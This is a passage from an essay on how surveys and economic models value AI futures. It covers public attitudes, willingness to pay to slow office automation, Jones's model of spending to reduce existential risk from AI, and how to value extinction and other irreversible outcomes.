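| **Valuation** | What would you give up to slow it down? | How she would feel once she lived with it |

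A person's answer to one survey question about an AI future is a poor guide to their answers to others. Someone might dread a change AI would bring, be sure it is coming and still oppose slowing it because they think other countries would go ahead anyway.

### Attitudes and forecasts

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) collected both attitudes and forecasts in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next decade, such as "AI raises living standards", and showed each of 1,100 people in Germany a random 15. Respondents rated each statement on four six-point scales: whether it will happen, how risky it is for them personally, how useful it is, and whether it is positive or negative.

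On a scale where 0 is neutral and 100 is the strongest possible answer, respondents leaned towards expecting the statements to come true (+13). They also considered them risky (+35) and more negative than positive (−20). They most expected AI to drive cars by itself (+69) and criminals to misuse AI (+68). They disliked criminal misuse the most (−66) and liked AI improving people's health the most (+24).

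Across the 71 statements, how likely people thought an outcome was had almost no relation to how much they liked it. Average risk and usefulness accounted for about 96% of the differences in how positively people rated the statements. This doesn't show that researchers have found nearly everything people care about, because respondents rated each statement on several similar scales in a row, and someone who dislikes an idea may mark it as risky, useless and negative without considering each separately. Brauner and colleagues had to drop a fifth scale, about harm to society, because the answers were nearly the same as those about personal risk.

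Wording also matters with statements this short. Respondents liked AI as a conversation partner in elderly care (+18) but rated AI that "reduces our need for interpersonal relationships" as one of the least useful possibilities (−37), even though the same care-home chatbot might fit both descriptions.

People's forecasts are easier to check than their attitudes. *What is Work For?* (2026) asked workers in four countries how likely AI or automation was to replace their job within ten years. Their estimates were highest in the occupations that early evidence also suggests might be automated. Workers may therefore have a reasonable idea of which jobs are exposed, but their forecasts don't show whether they fear losing their jobs or look forward to leaving them.

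Some survey questions ask people for their attitudes on the assumption that a forecast comes true. Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% Of Jobs, According to New Study* (2026) reports that support rose to 58% of jobs if AI became faster, cheaper and more capable. Respondents were told what customers would gain, but not what would happen to the workers. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*, an article about an American survey on the same subject, notes that the survey did not ask respondents about their own occupations. One of the researchers warns that people may become less comfortable when automation begins.

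### A preference for safety, without a price

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". It was written by either governments or technology firms and applied either nationally or internationally. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, with three pairs about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare.

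Proposals aimed at safety were about 12 percentage points more likely to win than proposals aimed at innovation. This figure understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. It implies that safety proposals won roughly 61% of the time when the aims differed. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about 3 points each. For the workplace, respondents had no clear preference between governments and firms.

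The preference for safety varied widely by country. It was 22 points in Britain, 21 in Germany and 17 in the United States, but only 3 in India and 1 in China, where it could be due to chance. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them barely changed the results.

These are policy preferences. They indicate which direction people want regulation to take, but not how far they would go, because the proposals didn't specify amounts. A respondent who chose safety might accept slower growth for a decade, or might change her mind if it cost her $20. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that major powers' policies often don't match public opinion. That is fair as a comparison of priorities, but nobody told respondents what they would have to give up for either one.

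### Trading salary for a safer job

*How Scary is Automation Risk?* (Gschwendt, 2024) describes a Swiss survey that had people weigh automation risk against salary. Almost 6,000 adults each made seven choices between careers for a hypothetical child of theirs, aged 40. The careers differed in salary, the probability that robots or AI could completely replace the job within ten years, and other features. On average, respondents would give up almost 20% of the median salary to lower that probability by 10 percentage points.

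A fifth of a salary over ten years comes to two years' pay. If the job disappeared after five years and the child earned nothing for the other five, a 10-point lower risk would save an average of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 years' pay. Respondents were therefore willing to give up about four times the income they could expect to save. They may value work for more than its pay, or want insurance against a disaster. But people also handle small changes in probability badly in surveys, and it is easy to give up part of a salary that belongs to an imaginary child.

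In a choice experiment with adolescents, Viarengo and co-authors found that willingness to work with generative AI depended on the risk of displacement, but also on how intensively the job used AI and what training was offered. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked how much people would pay, in dollars, for AI to do a particular task, and why they might refuse. Reasons for refusing included a wish for human judgment and enjoyment of the task itself.

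All these answers concern one person's career or errands in a society that otherwise stays the same. A parent who steers a child away from a threatened occupation assumes there are safer ones to enter.

### Do people reward what they say they want?

Researchers can't yet compare what people say they want from an automated society with how they judge one, but they can make that comparison for chatbots. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was that an AI model be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then wrote to several chatbots at once and rated each reply. The analysis covers 29,347 replies from 21 models.

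For seven of the stated priorities, Chen and colleagues measured a matching feature of each reply's text, such as the count of numbers and capitalized words for factual content. Stated priorities hardly predicted how much people rewarded these features. A one-standard-deviation increase in priority raised the effect of the matching feature by an average of 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, which could be chance. Length had the strongest influence on ratings, though no question had mentioned it. Replies one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher.

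Counting capital letters is a poor way to measure how factual a text is, so this result doesn't show that people don't know what they want. Chen and colleagues therefore also scored each chatbot by how factual, safe or creative *other* participants had found it. By this measure, the average effect of priorities was 0.93 points, about ten times as large as before. People who said they valued creativity tended to prefer chatbots that others found creative. Participants' abstract answers were meaningful, but didn't identify which features of a text would satisfy them.

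More specific comments were better evidence about specific features. For example, people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones. Even so, personal information barely helped to predict individual choices. A model that treated everyone alike ranked the two replies correctly in 65.8% of pairs. Adding stated priorities did not detectably improve this accuracy, and adding written comments raised it by only 0.13 percentage points.

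Participants gave safety an average importance of 80 out of 100, yet cautious phrases had almost no effect on their ratings, and refusals or disclaimers lowered ratings by 2 points. A developer who added more warnings because people said they wanted safe AI would probably have misunderstood them. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents also chose "safety", and a government could similarly misjudge which rules they had in mind.

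PRISM was also an easy test, because participants judged short replies soon after stating their priorities. It should be much harder to use what people say today about "fairness" or "human oversight" to predict how they will judge a changed society. PRISM's data come from paid online participants and older models, so the exact figures may not apply to current chatbots.

### A choice task about office automation

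To measure how much people value a future they haven't lived in, researchers would need to describe specific consequences and attach a cost. Suppose a government is considering a law to limit how fast large employers can replace office staff with AI. The following card is an invented example of what a choice experiment might show respondents.

| | No new law | Proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| **Today's office jobs that AI replaces within ten years** | 40 in 100 | 25 in 100 |
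| **People who lose these jobs and find similarly paid work within two years** | 50 in 100 | 50 in 100 |
| **Average wait for an insurance claim or a permit** | 2 days | 8 days |
| **Employers must keep enough trained staff to take the work back** | No | Yes |
| **Yearly cost to your household for ten years, in taxes and higher prices** | $0 | $200 |

The interviewer would say that the government will see the results, and that if the law passed, everyone would have to pay and could not spend that money on other things. She would then ask, "If the country voted tomorrow, which would you choose?" Other cards would change the figures. Five features are about as many as people can handle. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) puts the practical limit at six, beyond which respondents tire quickly.

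Suppose that the analysis gives a weight of 0.04 to each job in 100 that the law saves, 0.3 to keeping trained staff, −0.05 to each extra day of waiting and −0.002 to each dollar. The law saves 15 jobs in 100 and adds six days, so the most an average household would pay is

(15 × 0.04 + 0.3 − 6 × 0.05) / 0.002 = 0.6 / 0.002 = $300 a year.

At $200, the model predicts that 55% would vote for the law. In a country with 50 million households, the law would appear to be worth $15 billion a year. Whether that figure means anything depends on the description, what respondents know about such a life, and how far the change would reach.

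### Can the description avoid deciding the answer?

The card states that, without the law, AI will replace 40 jobs in 100 and that half the people affected will find similar work. Nobody knows either figure. If the card left out the second, optimists would picture better jobs and pessimists long unemployment, and their votes would reflect these guesses as well as their values.

Researchers can make the disputed forecast one of the features they vary. Suppose they find that each saved job has a weight of 0.07 when only 20 in 100 people find similar work, and 0.01 when 80 in 100 do. The benefit of trained staff and the drawback of waiting cancel out, so the law is worth 15 × 0.07 / 0.002 = $525 under the pessimistic forecast and 15 × 0.01 / 0.002 = $75 under the optimistic one. Readers can then use whichever forecast they believe.

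This works only for consequences that someone thought to list. The card doesn't mention who owns the AI systems, whether young people can still learn a profession, or how people spend their days. Borwein, Lee-Whiting and Magistro ran experiments in four countries to test whether information about the costs and benefits of automation changes how fair people think it is. That information depends on assumptions, such as how much competition a firm faces. A firm with many competitors would probably pass its savings on to customers, while one with few might keep them.

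A written story could convey more of daily life than a table, which Brauner notes can lead respondents to look at one or two features and ignore the rest. But if a language model writes the stories, its instructions carry the researcher's choices of tone and emphasis. The choice of theme matters as well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while those about existential risk had the least. (The researchers work for campaign and policy organizations that want to mobilize the public, so they had a practical interest in the result.)

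Trippenbach and colleagues also report that people rank AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment when asked about important problems. People interviewed only about office automation may therefore give a higher figure than they would if they were considering what else the government could do with their money.

### Has anyone lived through something similar?

Several groups know part of what it might be like when AI does most office work.

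| Group | What they have experienced | How their situation differs |
|---|---|---|
| **Laid-off office workers** | Losing their work and pay against their will | Most people around them still have jobs, and other employers are hiring |
| **Retirees** | Years without paid work | They expected to stop, often have pensions, and nobody thinks they ought to be working |
| **Lottery winners** | An income that doesn't depend on a job | They are richer than their old neighbours and can keep working if they like |

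Comparing these groups could help separate the effects of losing income from those of losing work. *On Paying Workers to Stop Working* contrasts two views of work. Workers should welcome any scheme that replaces their wages if work is only a way to earn a living, but they may refuse if it is also an end in itself. TIME's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026) describes a global survey on the choice between a job and a universal basic income, a guaranteed payment to every citizen. Lottery winners who quit their jobs could say what they miss about working when money isn't a problem, although those who hated their jobs were probably the quickest to leave.

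People whose workplaces have already introduced new technology are another source of evidence. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Forsey-Smerek and Shah, 2024) drew on a survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries, and more of them reported potential benefits than potential downsides for their safety, comfort and pay. But a survey of workers leaves out anyone who lost a job to the same technology and hasn't found another.

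A laid-off clerk may feel ashamed because her friends are working, and that shame might disappear if most of them had stopped too. But she can still apply for other clerical jobs today, which would be impossible if AI did them all. Her survey answers could make that future look worse or better than it would be, and we can't tell which from her experience alone.

### Would $300 still mean the same thing?

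Office automation would affect everyone through wages, prices and taxes, including people who have never worked in an office. Researchers therefore can't measure its effect on the public by adding up what individuals would pay to protect their own jobs, just as adding up what students would want to be paid to give up TikTok misstates its value to a campus. If every parent paid to move a child into the same few safe occupations, those occupations would become crowded and less secure. The choice card avoids this error by presenting a law for the whole country, but respondents then have to imagine how it would affect the whole economy.

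Money values are most reliable for changes too small to affect what money is worth to people. The Swiss figure is 20% of the median salary for a 10-percentage-point reduction in risk. At that rate, a 50-point reduction would be worth the entire salary, leaving nothing to live on, so the rate can't apply to large changes.

Large changes in income also make it unclear whose willingness to pay should count. Suppose two households, one earning $60,000 and the other $200,000, would each give 0.5% of their income for the law. They would pay $300 and $1,000. If automation then halved the first income and doubled the second, they would pay $150 and $2,000. The total would rise from $1,300 to $2,150 because the richer household gained more income than the poorer one lost, not because either cared more about the law.

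Researchers could ask people to answer as a percentage of their income, or as the extra years they would wait for some benefit of AI, and report the answers separately for different groups. This would make the survey more useful, but it wouldn't produce a single total for a future with very different incomes. A money value could still be reasonable for a modest law that delayed a few thousand redundancies, but it would be mostly guesswork for a choice between today's economy and one with little paid work.

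### Why ask anyway?

Refusing to use a doubtful survey estimate can introduce a large error, because governments will make decisions about automation with or without one. If officials count higher output and cheaper services but have no figure for the loss of work, they have in effect valued that loss at zero. After the Exxon Valdez spill, an estimate based only on lost recreation would have left out almost all of the value that the survey found.

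Without a survey, officials have to guess what the public wants, and their own preferences may be unusual. Decision-makers tend to have high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that people like these favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did.

A wide range of values can still be enough to decide whether to pass a law. In the invented example, the law was worth between $75 and $525 a year to the average household, depending on how easily displaced workers found new jobs. If it would cost $50 per household per year, it is worth passing under either forecast, and if it would cost $600, it isn't. At $200, the decision depends on which forecast is right, so the government should find out how quickly displaced workers are getting new jobs before it spends money on another survey of public values.

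Someone might quote the $300 figure without the range or the assumptions. Given his view of contingent valuation, Hausman would reply that a bad number is worse than none. He would be right if officials treated the figure as exact, and his objection is a good reason to publish the values under each forecast without an overall average.

### Asking about limits and control

Researchers could instead ask how society should handle a change whose results nobody can foresee. For example, a survey could ask who should be able to stop an AI system, how long a trial should last, and what employers should have to keep in place in case the system fails. People have relevant experience because they have dealt with appeals, product recalls, probation periods and officials who wouldn't admit a mistake. They can say that they want to be able to change their minds even if they don't know whether they would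 enjoy a life without office work.

This approach also accounts for the possibility that people's values will change. A vote today for or against an automated society would impose today's preferences on people who may have different ones in twenty years, while a reversible trial leaves more of the decision to them.

A reversible trial can be a better choice than a permanent change, even when nobody knows yet whether people would like the result. Suppose full automation would be worth +10 if people turned out to like it and −10 if they didn't, and each is equally likely (invented figures). Introducing it permanently has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. If a trial delays the benefits, success might be worth only 7, but failure would be worth −2 because people can go back. The trial's expected value is then 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2.5.

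But if the chance that people would like automation were above about 73%, the permanent change would have the higher expected value, because the loss from the delay would outweigh the benefit of the protection. Someone who asks only about control still needs a rough idea of how good or bad the outcomes could be. Questions about limits reduce how much respondents have to forecast, but they still require some forecasting.

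The questions also have to be concrete. "Should humans stay in control?" is as abstract as the priorities in PRISM, and nearly everyone could answer yes while meaning different things. It would be better to ask whether a regulator should be able to suspend an employer's AI system on a week's notice if errors in benefit payments double. Respondents should also be asked how long a delay in payments they would accept for that safeguard.

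A legal right to reverse a change may not be enough to reverse it in practice. Stockholm could have switched off its toll cameras in a day, but repealing a law would not give an insurer back the skills of claims handlers it dismissed five years ago. The choice card included a requirement to keep trained staff so that respondents could say whether being able to go back was worth paying for.

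## How can extinction and other permanent outcomes be valued?

Valuations of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of control over AI, can rely only on ex ante preferences, which people form before the outcome occurs, because nobody could correct people's ideas about these outcomes in time to matter. With dialysis, by contrast, patients can correct healthy people's ideas about what it is like.

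Governments already value the death of an individual, which nobody can report on from experience. Some economists have extended the method governments use to extinction.

### What people pay to avoid a small risk of dying

A transport department that is deciding whether a safer junction is worth its cost uses the *value of a statistical life*. This figure comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000 (invented figures). On average, this prevents one death among them, and together they would pay $10 million. In general,

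value of a statistical life = payment / reduction in risk = $1,000 / 0.0001 = $10 million.

The figure doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for $10 million. It summarizes how many people trade money against small risks.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes two ways to estimate what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. Researchers can ask people directly, or look at what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, and European agencies mainly on surveys. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

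Whichever method researchers use, they get a decision utility that they can't check against people's later reports. It probably depends on how much people enjoy their lives, how much they fear death and how much money they have.

### Jones's calculation for AI

The economist Charles Jones applied this method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth

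0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person,

which is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP, about $85,000. But the $100,000 pays for all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 or more. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests that spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate, depending on how well the spending works.

Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans cut back on economic activity enough to lose nearly 4% of GDP. If that was a reasonable response, a 1% risk of death from AI would seem to justify at least as much. Jones is cautious about the comparison because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. In earlier work, he and two colleagues calculated that Americans would be willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44% of them. That calculation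 also assumes a high value of life, so it isn't independent support for the AI figure.

The $100,000 assumes that money can remove the whole risk. Jones's fuller model drops this assumption. A typical person has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of about ten years, humanity either goes extinct or survives. She chooses x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V,

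where u(c) is what she gets from consumption now, δ(x) is the risk of extinction, V is the value of the rest of her life and β discounts it because it comes later. Spending lowers the risk according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how quickly spending removes it.

In the main version, the risk starts at 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table gives the result when one assumption changes.

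| Change to the main version | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations that varied several assumptions at once, with a starting risk from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third. The average depends on the ranges he chose, and nobody has good evidence about how much risk a given sum would remove.

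A rough test shows when the model recommends spending nothing. Multiply the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate by the number of years available, and then by the value of removing all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. If the result is below 1, even the first dollar does less good than it costs. In the main version, the result is

0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3.

With a starting risk of 0.1% instead of 1%, it falls to 0.3, and the model recommends no spending.

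The size of the risk is therefore at least as important as the value of a life, but experts disagree widely about it, and a survey of the public can't settle which of them is right. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* quotes lower forecasts for extinction from AI, up to 3% from specialists and no more than 0.38% from superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. At 0.38%, the test gives about 1.1, barely enough to justify spending anything.

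### From one person's risk to everyone's

People can't pay to remove large risks at the same rate they pay to reduce small ones. At $1,000 for each 1-in-10,000 reduction in the risk of death, removing a 50% risk would cost $5 million, which few people have. Jones's model accounts for this by assuming that each dollar a person gives up reduces her wellbeing more than the last. Someone who has given up 40% of her income loses about 2.8 times as much wellbeing from giving up another dollar as she did from the first.

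His simplified formula leaves out this limit and gives an optimal spending level of 40% of GDP, compared with 15.8% in the full model. Most of the difference arises because the simplified formula understates how quickly the risk reduction from each extra dollar shrinks as spending rises. Solving the full model as if every dollar of income mattered equally gives about 21%, so limited income accounts only for the drop from 21% to 15.8%.

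Income does not limit willingness to accept in the same way. A person who would pay at most $50,000 to remove a risk of extinction might refuse any sum to let a company create it. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be exposed to a risk of extinction, much as the public had a right to an unpolluted Alaskan coast, would say that Jones should ask how much compensation people would accept. But if many people would refuse any payment for even a tiny risk, the answers could not be added up to a usable total.

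Adding up individual deaths raises a separate problem. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a comment on Jones's paper, points out that Jones has to assume that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of losing each person. Evidence from Covid-19 and road safety can't test this assumption, because neither threatens extinction.

Chevalier looks instead at what governments spend on deflecting asteroids. She estimates that American spending of about $3 billion reduced the chance that an asteroid would wipe out the US population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. For 340 million people, that prevents about 4,080 deaths on average, so the implied value of a life is

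$3 billion / 4,080 ≈ $0.74 million,

a tenth of the $7.5 million that she takes as Jones's benchmark. She calls the estimate rough, and some of her assumptions may make the figure too low.

The low figure could mean that people consider extinction less bad than the sum of the deaths, but Chevalier offers other explanations. Voters may find it hard to judge the right budget for a very unlikely event. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence, and 60% put it at the top of the agency's priorities, so opposition doesn't seem to explain the low spending. Countries can also leave the work to others, because whoever deflects an asteroid protects everyone. By contrast, people who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves.

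An earlier model by Jones shows how much can depend on adding up deaths. It covers the choice of whether to develop AI at all, if AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. Slides by Jones (2025) give the largest acceptable risk as 33% if people value extra consumption highly even when they are rich, and 2% or lower if they value it less. For people who value it less, the figure rises to 25% if AI would also halve mortality by curing diseases such as cancer.

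The last result treats a death from AI and a death from cancer as equal, so only a person's total risk of dying matters. That is reasonable for a selfish person, but someone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than eight billion separate deaths would reject it. We can't use the wages of people in dangerous jobs to determine who is right, because each worker's choice concerns only her own death.

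### How much should future people count?

Jones's main version counts only people who are alive today. When he adds one future generation the size of today's population and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today, the best spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. If humanity might last for thousands of generations, a value that included all of them could outweigh nearly everything else governments do.

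Shulman and Thornley think governments should not use such a value. They argue that it would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk. For example, a government might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would not accept such policies, and many people don't believe that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed.

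They argue that governments should spend much more than they do even if future generations count for nothing. They propose a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that these measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since five billion is at least 5/9 of the world's population, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. The calculation continues:

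- 0.00055 × 330 million Americans = 181,500 lives saved on average
- 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion, after discounting by 7% a year for ten years

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. The $7 million is the lowest of the Department of Transportation's values and 7% is a high discount rate, so both choices lower the estimated benefit. The weakest number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. The measures would break even at about 0.06 points, or one chance in 1,600 of preventing a catastrophe. At most $10 billion of the cost is for AI safety and governance, so the total can't show whether spending on AI alone is worthwhile.

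Shulman and Thornley would still let governments pay for things that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilization. In their view, though, governments should spend only as much on them as living people are willing to pay, and people who care about the far future should try to persuade everyone else. This rule is workable for a democratic government, but it doesn't determine how much future lives matter, because future people, who have the most to lose, cannot vote or pay.

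### How bad do people think extinction would be?

A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit can be used to test whether people simply add up deaths. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapted it for surveys in Britain and the United States. Most respondents ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people as second, and one that kills everyone as the worst.

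The researchers then asked these respondents which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% of people dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. Measured in deaths, the first difference is four times as large. Someone who considers the second greater thinks extinction is uniquely bad, presumably because humanity can recover from losing 80% of its people. Parfit considered the second difference greater but expected most people to disagree.

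Other respondents answered a changed version of the question. The table gives the share who considered extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children, but nobody is killed | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder that humanity could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
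| Humanity would have a very long and extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

In the basic version, most people agreed with Parfit's prediction, which gives some support to Jones's method of adding up deaths. Schubert and colleagues conclude that respondents were thinking mainly of the victims and not of the long-term consequences. The zebra version fits this explanation, because people probably feel less strongly about dying zebras. (The 29% for Americans in the version about childlessness could differ from 19% by chance.)

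The version with the reminder mostly draws attention to something respondents could have worked out for themselves, and it doubled the share in both countries. The final version adds a promise nobody can make, that there will be no wars, crime or depression. A researcher who wanted a high value for preventing extinction could get one by describing a wonderful future, and no one could prove the description false.

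More recent surveys also find that answers depend on the question. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans about extinction from any cause. Of 185 respondents, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". But when another 251 people ranked eight issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes.

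The first group also said what share of the world's income should go towards reducing the risk. The median answer was 11%, although they thought only 2% was being spent. The 11% is close to Jones's results, but that is weak support for either figure because nobody asked respondents to give up any of their own income or told them what else the money could buy.

Their priorities also didn't follow from their beliefs about probability. The median respondent put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% before preventing it became the top priority. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Considering the city first lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%. Yet this half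 gave extinction no more priority than the other half when dividing limited resources between extinction and issues such as healthcare.

### Agreement about extinction from AI

Surveys about AI usually ask whether people agree with a statement. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A survey by the research organization Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed.

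In a follow-up, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted opponents' reasons. Of these opponents, 36% said other priorities were more important, 23.4% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought AI was not yet a threat. One person said Siri couldn't even take down a text message reliably. AI has improved greatly since then, so fewer people might give that reason today. Some other opponents disagreed only with the comparison to nuclear war and might still want governments to act.

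There seem to be no figures from 2025 or 2026 for the same statement, but campaign groups have asked related questions. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought that advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. A majority wanted expert-level AI never to be built, or to be built only after it was confirmed that it could be made safe and controlled. According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), US voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 14%. They also wanted the most powerful systems built only if people could shut them down.

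Both organizations campaign on AI, and both surveys measure policy preferences. A voter who wants a shutdown switch may be thinking of extinction, a power cut or a fraudulent chatbot. People may also prefer to avoid the subject of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues found that it was the least effective theme for mobilizing the public, and suggest that this is partly because people don't like to think about death.

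No published survey appears to have asked people what they would pay to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. A researcher could copy the Exxon Valdez survey and ask respondents to vote on a programme that would lower the risk from 1% to 0.5% for a fixed tax. Respondents would have to accept both numbers, although experts don't agree on either. They would also have to value a 0.5-point reduction more than a 0.1-point one, and respondents often fail this kind of test in surveys about small probabilities. The answers would still show whether people who call extinction a global priority would vote for a $500 tax to make it less likely.

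### Permanent changes that people would survive

The value of a statistical life can't be used to value a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies. A researcher could instead adapt the standard gamble, assigning extinction a value of 0 and a future under human control a value of 1. Suppose a respondent compares two options. In the first, people live comfortably in a society run by AI systems that nobody can ever overrule. The second is a gamble with a 90% chance of keeping human control and a 10% chance of extinction. If she finds the two equally good, she values the first option at 0.9.

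The answer would depend heavily on the word "comfortably". Someone might rate a cruel version of the same future below 0, meaning worse than extinction. Forecasts often don't separate these outcomes. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance to AI causing either extinction or humanity's "permanent and severe disempowerment". An expected loss is hard to calculate from a single probability that covers outcomes with such different values. People born after the change might also approve of it because it had shaped what they wanted.

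If a change is permanent, it may be worth waiting to learn more before making it. The economists Kenneth Arrow, who later co-chaired the NOAA panel, and Anthony Fisher made this argument about natural areas in 1974. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still build a dam there next year, but if it floods the valley now, it can't get the original valley back. Jones mentions a similar result from 2024, when Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showed that delaying a transformative technology can be the best choice if the harm it causes is irreversible.

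Suppose that a permanent change has a 60% chance of being worth +100 and a 40% chance of being worth −200 (invented figures). Making the change now has an expected value of

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−200) = −20.

A government that had to decide today would refuse, which is worth 0. But suppose it can spend 5 to find out which outcome it would get, and then make the change only if the outcome is good. The expected value is

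0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 5 = 55.

This assumes that the delay reveals the answer with certainty. If research gives the right answer only 80% of the time, the government will sometimes miss a good outcome and sometimes accept a bad one. The expected value falls to

0.6 × 0.8 × 100 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−200) − 5 = 27.

If the research is right less than about 61% of the time, it isn't worth its cost.

Tests could provide advance evidence about whether an AI system lets people shut it down, but they couldn't show whether people would be content after decades in a society they were unable to change. Even volunteers who lived under an AI system's decisions for a year would know that they could leave.

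The loss from delay may also be much greater than 5. If AI would cure diseases, some people will die of them before the research is finished, and those deaths are irreversible too. In the example with certain answers, waiting is better than refusing outright as long as the loss from delay is less than 60.

Other countries might not wait either. Chevalier warns that if the United States restrains its AI development, countries that need the economic benefits more may press ahead. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival makes the same permanent change for everyone before the research is finished. The expected value of waiting is then

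0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × (−20) − 5 = 15.

Waiting is still better than making the change now, which is worth −20. But the value of waiting has dropped from 55 to 15, so an agreement that stopped the rival from going first would be worth 40.
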